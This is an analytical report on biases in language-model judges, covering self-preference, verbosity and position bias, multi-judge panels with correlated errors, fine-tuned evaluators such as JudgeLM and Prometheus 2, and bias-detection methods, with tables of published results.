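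The number of judges from each family matters too. If Soumik's five judges formed a panel, it would have two Gemini models and one model each from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. With the same d, a Gemini candidate would gain 2d/5, or 2.7 points, and a Claude candidate would gain 1.3. Using only judges from families with no candidates would avoid the problem, as long as those judges don't favour a candidate for some other reason, such as similar training data.

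A majority vote doesn't divide the bonus by k. One judge's favouritism changes the result only when the other judges are evenly split, so the bonus is

d × P(the other judges are evenly split)

Suppose a panel has three judges, and the two unrelated ones are equally likely to choose either answer. If they judge independently, they disagree half the time, so the bonus is 0.034. Averaging would give 0.022. If the two unrelated judges each choose the better answer 90% of the time, they disagree on 18% of pairs, and the bonus falls to 0.012. A vote therefore reduces favouritism more than an average does when one answer is clearly better, but less when the answers are close.

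### Barring judges from their own family's answers

A panel can altogether remove the bonus that judges give their own family's answers by barring them from scoring those answers. With direct scoring or checklists, however, this makes candidates' scores harder to compare, because a different set of judges scores each candidate and some judges are stricter than others.

Let s_f be the amount that family f's judge adds to every candidate's score, and s̄ the average of this amount over all k judges. Barring that judge changes its family's average score, apart from any favouritism, by

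(s̄ − s_f) / (k − 1)

Under this rule, a candidate gains if its own family's judge is strict, because that judge scores only the other candidates, and loses if the judge is lenient.

The judges that Pombal and colleagues tested on programming problems differ enough for this to matter. The last two columns of the next table use their figures to estimate how often a candidate's failures would pass on a panel of five judges from 2025. The estimates average the judges' verdicts and assume that each judge treats all other families' failures alike.

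| Candidate | Its judge's pass rate for unrelated models' failures | All five judges | Own judge barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 34.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.6% | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.9% | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.9% | 30.9% | 19.2% |

With all five judges, the gap between the most and least generously treated candidates is 7.5 points. Excluding each candidate's own judge widens the gap to 14 points, even though no judge can then favour itself. GPT-5 loses little from this exclusion because its own judge is very strict with the other candidates.

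One solution is to estimate how strict each judge is and correct for it. A regression can do this with one term for each candidate and one for each judge:

score = candidate term + judge term + error

The judge term accounts for each judge's general strictness, so candidates remain comparable even if different judges scored them. Subtracting each judge's average score is simpler but less reliable, because the averages come from different sets of candidates. A judge from the strongest family would have scored only candidates from weaker families, so its low average would make it look stricter than it is.

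In pairwise comparison, a panel can exclude judges from either candidate's model family. The same judges then evaluate both answers, so differences in strictness don't matter. But if the candidates come from two different families represented on a four-judge panel, only two judges remain, and a disagreement between them produces a tie.

### A preference for length that most judges share

Averaging cancels a length preference only if some judges lean the other way. On Soumik's padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer answer (a positive score), while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the shorter one. If a panel of these five judges from 2024 and 2025 averaged their baseline verdicts, its score would be

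(0.40 − 0.12 − 0.04 + 0.44 + 0.24) / 5 = +0.18

This is better than three of the judges but much worse than GPT-4o, the most neutral one. Keeping only one Gemini model would give +0.17 with Pro or +0.13 with Flash. Adding more families would help only if their judges had a weaker preference for length.

A majority vote could be more biased than the average of the judges' scores. Suppose there are no ties and the judges decide independently. A score of b then means that a judge picks the longer answer with probability (1 + b)/2, so the five judges pick it 70%, 44%, 48%, 72% and 62% of the time. At least three of them pick it in about 67% of pairs, which gives the panel a score of about +0.35, nearly twice the average. Voting amplifies a bias that most of the judges share, just as it would amplify their accuracy if most of them were usually right. Real judges' verdicts are correlated, which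 would probably weaken this effect.

Formatting is a more extreme case because all five judges preferred Markdown to plain prose. Their average score was +0.53. GPT-4o had the lowest score, +0.10, so no panel drawn from these five could have a lower average than that.

A developer could try to choose judges whose preferences cancel. On the padded pairs, the average is zero if Claude Sonnet 4 gets twice the weight of Gemini 2.5 Flash. But with Soumik's step-by-step prompt, their scores change to +0.06 and +0.32 respectively, and the same weights give an average of +0.15. The developer would therefore need to recheck the weights on new pairs whenever the prompt or a judge changes.

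### A five-judge panel on checkable criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The judges voted on each criterion in IFEval, which tests instruction following, and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. A program can check the answers in both.

The table gives the self-preference ratio for each judge alone, then for the panel's majority verdicts on the same model's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

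| Member | IFEval, alone | IFEval, panel | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

The largest improvement was for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18. The panel was still about four times as likely to overlook a failure by GPT-5 as one by an unrelated model. GPT-5's bias toward its own solutions can't be the only cause, because at least two other judges had to vote with it. GPT-5's failures were often in solutions that all the judges found hard to assess, so difficulty probably explains some of the remaining difference.

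Pombal and colleagues report that the panel significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five members on LiveCodeBench. The ratio fell for those four, but only GPT-5 and Claude, of all five members, clearly moved closer to 1, which represents equal treatment. Gemma's ratio went from 1.03 to 0.41 and Llama's from 1.34 to 0.48, so both ended further from 1, and the panel was less than half as likely to overlook their failures as those of unrelated models. This could be because weaker programmers make more obvious mistakes.

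On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio fell by 0.37, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.49 to a rise of 0.69. The paper says panels lowered self-preference "across the board" on this benchmark, a stronger claim than these results support.

The judges also made some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. The researchers looked at criteria that every candidate had failed, where the right verdict was always "not met". Any agreement beyond chance about which answers to pass must then come from shared errors. They measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.154 on 1,850 verdicts from LiveCodeBench and 0.308 on 60 from IFEval.

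#### Do better judges make a fairer panel?

Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel reduces self-preference mainly by including high-quality judges, and that family diversity contributes less. They base this on a regression over all 2,497 panels of two to six judges that can be formed from their 12 models. The regression doesn't support the conclusion, for two reasons.

The regression's outcome is the average of the panel members' individual self-preference ratios, not the ratio of the panel's majority verdict, so the regression can't show whether voting reduced self-preference. For example, GPT-5's individual ratio of 20.15 would be included in the average even for the panel where voting cut it to 4.18.

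The coefficient for judge quality is also positive, so more accurate judges tended to show more self-preference. A panel whose members were 10 percentage points more accurate on average had a mean ratio about 0.23 higher on IFEval and 1.76 higher on LiveCodeBench. Much of the LiveCodeBench result probably comes from GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, which are accurate judges with very high ratios. The coefficient for the number of families is also positive, but it is small on IFEval and not significant on LiveCodeBench.

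Accurate judges may still improve a panel, since they are less likely to pass another model's failures. To test this, the researchers would have to calculate each panel's majority verdict and use its ratio as the outcome. They would also need to allow for overlap between panels, because all 2,497 are combinations of the same 12 judges.

#### Leaving one family out

A family can benefit from having a judge on the panel. In another test, Pombal and colleagues used a five-judge vote as the answer key for HealthBench. When they left each judge's family out of that vote, the self-preference ratio rose clearly only for GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5.

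GPT-oss-120B had been one of the five voters but GPT-5 had not, so GPT-5's ratio rose because a model from the same family was removed. One vote in five therefore made a noticeable difference for only one family.

The test changes the answer key, not a panel grading candidates, so it doesn't measure how much a family's score rises when it has a judge on the panel. But anyone who uses a panel's verdicts as the standard for testing judges should keep the family under test off that panel.

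### Nine judges with about two independent votes

Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how close a real panel comes to independence. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, all dating from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

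The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "a man is cooking" follows from "a man is boiling an egg". Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The study used 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets.

#### The formula

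Give each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. The correlation between two judges' lists, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each judge's errors have variance v and every pair has the same correlation, the average of k judges has variance

v · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

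n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391. For nine judges, the result is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

The benefit of adding judges shrinks quickly. With the same correlation, three judges provide 1.68 effective votes and five provide 1.95. No number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or 2.56.

The correlation is calculated as if the human label were always right, but some items are ambiguous. Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain most of the result, though. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.060. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

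#### What the panel gained

The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member. RewardBench is closer to ordinary judging because the judge has to pick the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

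The best single judge, which was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, matched or beat the panel every time. This comparison favours the single judge, because nobody knows which judge is best until they have checked the answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random. These results fit those of Verga and colleagues, whose panel was a safe choice but not much better than its best member.

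Unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

Choosing judges from different families didn't solve the problem. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

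Asking the judges for reasoning didn't help either. With a chain of thought, the average correlation on MNLI rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature made almost no difference to the number of effective votes.

The formula describes how quickly errors average out, so these results don't mean that nine judges only halve family preference. If one judge in nine adds a bonus of d to its family's candidates, the average bonus is d/9, but a preference that all nine share doesn't shrink. This is true however strongly the judges' other errors are correlated. The formula alone can't detect a shared preference because it measures whether judges fail on the same items, not which answers those failures favour.

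### How much the choice of judges changes the results

Awuni and colleagues used their Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges from 2024 to measure how often results depend on which judges are on the panel. Their reference panel had one judge from each family. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates disagreed with the reference panel in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

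Removing one family from the four-judge panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results. Replacing the panel with Qwen alone changed 22.1%, and replacing it with Gemma alone changed 58.3%.

Family preference can't be the only cause of these changes. Gemma's verdicts often changed with the order of the answers, and the researchers estimate that it would choose the first answer about 88% of the time if it were following position alone. A small panel that includes such a judge can differ from the reference without favouring any family. The 18.5% therefore measures how sensitive results are to the choice of judges and can't be compared directly with the 6.7-point family preference.

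The four-judge panel is also an imperfect reference. On 266 pairs where two human annotators agreed, its verdict matched theirs 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common human verdict. Some of the changed results may therefore have been improvements.

The measured bias also depended on the choice of judges. Removing the Qwen judge lowered average family preference from 0.067 to 0.037, while removing any other judge raised it to between 0.071 and 0.091. Awuni and colleagues recommend not letting one candidate's family dominate the panel and reporting how results change with different judges. A simple way to check for such changes is to remove one judge at a time and recalculate the ranking. If two candidates swap places, the panel doesn't rank them reliably.

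### Letting the judges debate

In some systems, the judges read each other's arguments before the final verdict. This could help if one judge spots a factual error that the others missed, but it could also spread a bias. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such systems in *Judging with Many Minds* and, according to Soumik, found that more perspectives can amplify some biases instead of reducing them.

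This could happen if one judge persuades others to share its preference for a given family. The bonus of d/k assumes that only one judge has that preference. If m judges share it, the bonus becomes m·d/k. With four judges and a d of 0.067, persuading one other judge doubles the bonus from 1.7 to 3.4 points. A preference for length could spread in a similar way, because a judge that likes the padded egg answer can list every extra sentence as a merit, while a judge that prefers the short answer has less to point to.

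One precaution is to record each judge's verdict before and after the debate. If the length score on padded pairs rises, the discussion has made the bias worse. On pairs with a known right answer, comparing the verdicts would show whether the judges were correcting errors or just coming to agree.

### Combining scores while allowing for shared bias

Another approach keeps the judges separate but combines their scores with a statistical model. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose this in *CARE*, which models the biases that can affect several judges at once. Kohli, citing an earlier version, reports that the method reduces the error of the combined score by up to 25%.

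A simplified example shows why this can work better than an average. Let q be an answer's quality and L its excess length. Suppose two judges give the scores

s₁ = q + 0.1L
s₂ = q + 0.5L

The average is q + 0.3L, so padding still raises the score. But if we know how strongly each judge responds to length, we can recover the quality exactly:

q = 1.25s₁ − 0.25s₂

The judge whose scores rise more with length gets a negative weight, because its score helps estimate how much padding to subtract. If both judges responded to length equally, their scores would be identical and no weighting could separate quality from length. The method would then need outside information, such as a direct measurement of length or some human judgments.

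Real judges are noisier than this, and weights based on their correlations can be unstable. Kohli used the correct labels for part of the data to set weights meant to reduce correlated errors. These weights raised the panel's accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Simpler methods, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

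Kohli argues that methods like *CARE* face the same limit, since judges from different families share nearly as many errors as judges from the same family. This concern is reasonable for mistakes that no judge catches. It applies less to length, because a program can measure length directly and the model doesn't have to infer it from disagreements between judges.

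## Open models fine-tuned to judge

A developer who can download a model's weights can train the judge itself instead of correcting its scores afterwards. A fine-tuned evaluator is a language model, usually a small open one, trained further on examples of judging. It is cheap to run, keeps the answers on the developer's own machines, and doesn't change unless the developer changes it. Researchers built the first ones mainly for these reasons rather than to reduce verbosity or self-preference bias.

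### How JudgeLM learned to judge

The recipe in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) is typical. The team took 105,000 questions from existing collections, gathered answers from 11 open models, and drew two answers at random for each question. GPT-4, the teacher model, scored both answers and explained the scores. The team kept 5,000 questions for testing and used the rest for training. GPT-4's verdicts cost about $4,000.

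The student was Vicuna, an open model from 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Training of this kind adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −log P(teacher's scores and reasons | question, answer A, answer B)

The loss falls as the student model assigns more probability to what GPT-4 wrote. It doesn't depend on which answer is better, so the student learns GPT-4's systematic mistakes along with its good judgments.

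The student partly learns the format. Before training, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the test questions, while JudgeLM never failed. JudgeLM writes the scores before the reasons, so a user who only wants verdicts can skip the reasons. This cut the time the 7B version took to judge 5,000 pairs on eight GPUs from 50 minutes to 3.

When a judge gives its scores before its reasons, the reasons can't influence the verdict. In a small trial, a version that gave its reasons before its scores agreed with GPT-4 about as often as the scores-first version (75.5% against 75.9%) but was much less biased towards the first answer.

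JudgeLM-33B was fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgments and agreed with GPT-4 on about 90% of test pairs. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 82% agreement between humans on MT-Bench, but the 90% only measures how well the model learned to imitate GPT-4. On the human-labeled test set from PandaLM, an earlier evaluator, JudgeLM-33B matched the human labels 75.2% of the time.

### Swapped answers and missing references

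To reduce position bias, Zhu and colleagues added a copy of each training example with the answers and their scores swapped. Training on both versions means that favouring one position does not help the judge predict the scores.

JudgeLM was also trained with reference answers, which required GPT-4 to judge the pairs again. A judge trained without references did worse when it received one. A method called reference drop therefore removes the reference from randomly chosen training examples, so that the judge learns to judge with or without one.

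The table shows these trials with the 7B model and 3,500 training examples. Consistency is the percentage of verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers changes. The last column shows how much more often the judge preferred the first answer than the second, in percentage points.

| Training | Reference in the test | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Lean to first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
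| Without references | no | 75.9 | 73.5 | 13.1 |
| Without references, plus swapped copies | no | 76.5 | 78.9 | 9.6 |
| Without references | yes | 73.1 | 67.8 | 26.6 |
| With references | yes | 80.2 | 81.2 | 4.3 |
| With references | no | 75.7 | 73.4 | 15.2 |
| Reference drop | yes | 80.4 | 81.2 | 4.2 |
| Reference drop | no | 76.9 | 77.1 | 11.7 |

Giving a reference answer to the judge trained without them doubled its bias towards the first answer. Reference answers can therefore do harm if a judge's training didn't include any.

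The final models, trained on 100,000 examples with all three techniques, agreed with GPT-4 slightly less than plain versions did when judging without a reference (89.0% against 90.1% for the 33B model), but they were more consistent (91.4% against 87.9%).

Swapping works because the order of the answers should never affect the verdict, so the correct verdict for the new example is known. One could treat length similarly by adding pairs in which a padded answer ties with or loses to the original. Zhu and colleagues addressed position, missing knowledge and prompt format, but not length or authorship.

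### Training with rubrics

JudgeLM learned one general idea of quality. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, trained an evaluator to apply whatever criterion the user supplies. For direct scoring, it learns the mapping

(instruction, answer, reference, rubric) → (feedback, score from 1 to 5)

and for pairwise comparison

(instruction, answer A, answer B, reference, criterion) → (feedback, A or B)

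In principle, this lets the user decide whether length counts. The short egg answer should win if the criterion is brevity, but an answer that also explains how to adjust for egg size should do better if the criterion is thoroughness.

The training data covered 1,000 criteria and 20,000 instructions. Each instruction had five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, which gave ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 pairs in total. GPT-4 wrote the feedback comparing the two answers in each pair. The data contained equal numbers of each score and equal numbers of wins for A and B, so the student model couldn't do well by favouring one score or position. The data wasn't balanced for length, however. If answers that earned a 5 tend to be longer than those that earned a 1, the student can learn to judge by length.

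Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the model on scoring and another on comparison, then merged them. In the simplest form of merging, every weight in the final model is

θ = α · θ(scoring) + (1 − α) · θ(comparison)

The merged evaluator based on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, agreed with humans on 79.2% of pairs, averaged over three test sets. Agreement was 75.3% for a single model trained on both tasks at once and 74.6% for Mixtral without judge training.

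Prometheus 2 is less flexible than a general model. It can only score an answer from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers, so it can't mark a checklist or declare a tie between a short answer and a padded one.

### High agreement, poor results on bias tests

The early evaluators did well on test sets that resembled their training data. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested JudgeLM-7B, PandaLM-7B, Auto-J-13B and the first Prometheus, all from 2023. On JudgeLM's test set, JudgeLM was right 82.4% of the time and GPT-4 84.2%. On Prometheus's test set, Prometheus had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.

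The four fine-tuned evaluators did much worse on other tests. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and when asked to compare pairs from JudgeLM's test set, it was right only 24.6% of the time. Having it score the two answers separately raised this to 54.2%. On MT-Bench, the four evaluators were right 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

The weakest results came from LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the four adversarial sets weighted equally.

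| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0 | 26.7 |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0 | 28.3 |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0 | 25.0 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62.0 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 73.1 |

All four did worse than chance on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, partly because its designers had picked pairs that tended to fool GPT-3.5. DeBERTa, a small model that Huang and colleagues trained to output only a verdict, did better than the evaluators that write text. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to produce fluent, wordy text may also learn to rate such text higher.

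Fine-tuning also made the evaluators less responsive to their prompts. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to the format they had learned. Asking Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one aspect, such as factual accuracy, also made little difference. Telling such a judge to ignore length may therefore have no effect.

The team proposes leaving the verdict to GPT-4 when the evaluator's confidence is low. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost, but it wouldn't catch a bias toward padded answers when the evaluator's confidence is high.

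#### Later evaluators

A judge's agreement with humans can improve while its resistance to length bias gets worse, as happened with Prometheus 2. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built the *OffsetBias* set of 160 test cases, in which a particular kind of flaw makes the wrong answer tempting. On the 34 cases about length, the original Mixtral model was right 12 times and the Prometheus 2 evaluator built from it only 5 times. The difference of seven cases could be partly chance, but there is no sign that better agreement with humans reduced verbosity bias.

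*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) includes a similar comparison for Skywork's evaluator, which is built on Llama 3.1-70B (both from 2024). The verbosity test pairs a bare correct number with a long wrong solution. In the majority test, the prompt falsely states that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer. In the tone test, the correct option has a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong ones are cheerful. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, and in the position test a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders.

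| Test | Llama 3.1-70B | Skywork evaluator | Prometheus 2 (8x7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 56.2 | 59.2 | 22.6 |
| Position | 53.4 | 60.6 | 39.4 |
| Majority claim | 65.6 | 66.4 | 1.4 |
| Tone | 86.1 | 61.4 | 36.2 |

Skywork's training made the judge more consistent when the answers were presented in a different order, but barely changed how it responded to their length. It also made the judge much easier to mislead with a cheerful tone, which its overall accuracy wouldn't show.

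### Inheriting the teacher's taste

JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 are fine-tuned from different open models, but both were trained on GPT-4's judgments. If GPT-4 favours its own answers, these judges may learn to favour GPT-4's answers rather than their own.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by training two copies of Mistral-7B, a 2024 model, on the same pairs of answers. One copy learned from GPT-4's verdicts and feedback, and the other from GPT-3.5's. Both then judged pairs in which GPT-4 had been prompted to write the worse answer by going off topic, making mistakes or leaving things out, and another model had written the better one. The table gives accuracy in percent for two sets of training pairs, one from Auto-J and one from Prometheus 2.

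| Training pairs | Teacher | MT-Bench | Pairs with a bad GPT-4 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 26.9 |
| Auto-J | GPT-4 | 70.0 | 18.2 |
| Prometheus 2 | GPT-3.5 | 68.1 | 31.4 |
| Prometheus 2 | GPT-4 | 73.4 | 25.3 |

Judges trained by GPT-4 agreed with humans more often than those trained by GPT-3.5, but they were also more likely to choose GPT-4's bad answers. A bias toward GPT-4 can't explain most of these errors, because the judges trained by GPT-3.5 also failed on about 70% of the same pairs. The bad answers were designed to be tempting, and judges trained by GPT-4 might be more likely to choose such answers whoever wrote them. Testing the judges on equally tempting bad answers from another model would distinguish between the two explanations.

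The team also trained students only on pairs where both teachers had given the same verdict, so that only the feedback differed. GPT-4's students still did worse on GPT-4's bad answers, by 5.0 points with the Auto-J pairs and 7.3 with the Prometheus 2 pairs. Liu, Li and colleagues report that this gap is smaller than before, but it shrank only with the Auto-J pairs. With the Prometheus 2 pairs, it grew from 6.1 points to 7.3.

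A student model can therefore learn its teacher's preferences from the explanation attached to a verdict, even when the verdict is correct. In the examples the team examined, GPT-4's feedback praised citations, depth and the amount of information. Its student then preferred a vivid, knowledgeable answer that was off topic. Longer answers have more room for these qualities, so a student may learn to prefer longer answers as well as its teacher's.

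The proposed remedy adds a second, smaller model as an assistant. The team first trains a filter on pairs where the teacher and assistant agree, then uses it to drop training examples with little difference between the two answers. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's feedback to account for them. Liu, Li and colleagues report that this reduced the bias while keeping accuracy high on six benchmarks. The filter will keep any bias that the teacher and assistant share, and one of the two assistants, GPT-3.5, is from the same family as GPT-4.

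### When the judge has taught the candidate

A judge can also be linked to a candidate through the candidate's training. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, then use the same large model as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a judge favours the model trained on its answers. The judge in this experiment has no special training and never sees its own answers.

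GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B, all from 2024, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate student copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They started from versions without instruction training so the students wouldn't already have learned from another model's answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

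Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of model i. Let Mᵢ be the average of the win rates that judges i and j give that student, and define Mⱼ in the same way for the other student. The leakage score is

leakage = ½ · [ (W(i, i) − Mᵢ)/Mᵢ + (W(j, j) − Mⱼ)/Mⱼ ]

Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges, and the score is 20%. A difference in quality between the students can't create a positive score by itself, because both judges see the same answers, but it can inflate one. If the first student gets 90% from its own judge and 70% from the other, the judges still differ by 20 points, but the score is 31%.

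| The two models that taught and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores are averages over the two benchmarks. Four of the six are large enough that they could easily change a ranking. The effect grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the judge, and it was strongest in the smallest students.

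All four large scores involve Gemini, but the scores alone make it hard to tell which judge is responsible. With no ties, both halves of the formula reflect the same disagreement between two judges, so one biased judge could produce the whole score. A score near zero doesn't prove fairness either, because GPT-4o and Llama may have similar tastes and favour both students equally against other candidates.

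Li, Sun and colleagues report that judges have difficulty recognising their students' answers. This fits Wataoka and colleagues' familiarity account.

They also describe two looser links, in which the judge descends from the model that wrote the training data or belongs to the same family, and found that closer links produced more bias. An evaluator trained on GPT-4's verdicts might therefore favour a candidate trained on GPT-4's answers, even if their base models are unrelated. When choosing an evaluator, it helps to know which model supplied its training verdicts as well as which family it belongs to. A panel of JudgeLM and Prometheus 2, for example, would look diverse even though both were trained on GPT-4's verdicts.

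### Training on tempting wrong answers

*OffsetBias* is also a training dataset meant to teach judges to reject answers that look good but are wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues took their pairs containing bad GPT-4 answers from this project.

Park and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B (2024) before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary judging data, and after fine-tuning with *OffsetBias*. The table gives the percentage of their 160 test cases that it judged correctly.

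| What makes the wrong answer tempting | Cases | Before | Ordinary data | With *OffsetBias* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is longer | 34 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| It has impressive specifics | 28 | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| It invents material the user forgot to supply | 26 | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 |
| It continues a text instead of following the instruction | 24 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| It obeys an instruction inside the text | 24 | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
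| It offers familiar but irrelevant knowledge | 24 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| All cases | 160 | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 |

Training on ordinary judging data brought most of the improvement on length, raising the number of correct verdicts from 8 to 26 out of 34. With *OffsetBias* the judge got 29, but a difference of three could be chance. Ordinary data also made the judge worse in two other groups. For example, when a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text, the right response is to ask for it. After ordinary training, the judge more often preferred a made-up summary. *OffsetBias* fixed this, and its benefit is clearest here.

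Training on the ordinary data reduced Llama's verbosity bias, but fine-tuning Mixtral on GPT-4's feedback to create Prometheus 2 seems to have made its bias worse. Whether judge training reduces verbosity bias therefore appears to depend on the training examples.

The same team designed the training data and these tests, so the results may not carry over to flaws it didn't think of. Also, if GPT-4 wrote most of the bad answers and other models most of the good ones, the judge could learn to reject GPT-4's style instead of the flaws. Having the judge compare ordinary GPT-4 answers with other models' answers, before and after training, would reveal this bias.

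### A model trained to spot biased verdicts

The detector in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* leaves the judge unchanged, so it also works with commercial models. It reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis ending in a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats, up to a limit, until the detector finds no bias.

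To train it, the researchers made two versions of each example. For verbosity, they used school mathematics problems. The first version pairs a correct worked solution with a wrong one of similar length. The second cuts the correct solution to its final number, about 2 tokens against 139. A judge's verdict counts as biased if the judge picks the correct answer in the first version but the wrong one in the second. The researchers built similar sets for position, majority claims and tone. A larger reasoning model then explained whether each verdict was biased, and the researchers kept 1,670 explanations that reached the right conclusion.

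The 8B detector raised the accuracy of eight judges from 2024 by an average of 37.2 points on verbosity, 9.9 on majority claims and 8.5 on tone. A prompt telling Llama 3.1-70B to avoid the bias raised its accuracy on verbosity only from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%.

However, the verbosity test partly measures mathematical ability. Cutting the correct answer to a number removes the working, so the judge has to solve the problem to know that the number is right. With the detector's help, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on this test rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but the share of problems it got right both with the bare number and with two full solutions rose only from 15.2% to 44.0%. On another 48% of problems, it was right with the bare number but wrong with two full solutions, an error that the researchers' definition doesn't count as verbosity bias.

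Either the detector solved these problems for the judge, or it taught the judge to prefer short answers. To check, the researchers built examples in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels got all of them wrong, while the one trained on explanations remained accurate. So that detector probably did more than look at length, and much of the gain may come from adding a more competent second judge.

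The gains were much smaller on tests from outside the project. The next table gives the average accuracy of the same eight judges, in percent.

| Test | No detector | 8B detector | 14B detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, verbosity | 68.1 | 69.1 | 79.2 |
| JudgeBench, verbosity | 70.5 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
| LLMBar, majority claim | 69.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| JudgeBench, majority claim | 57.8 | 59.5 | 62.4 |

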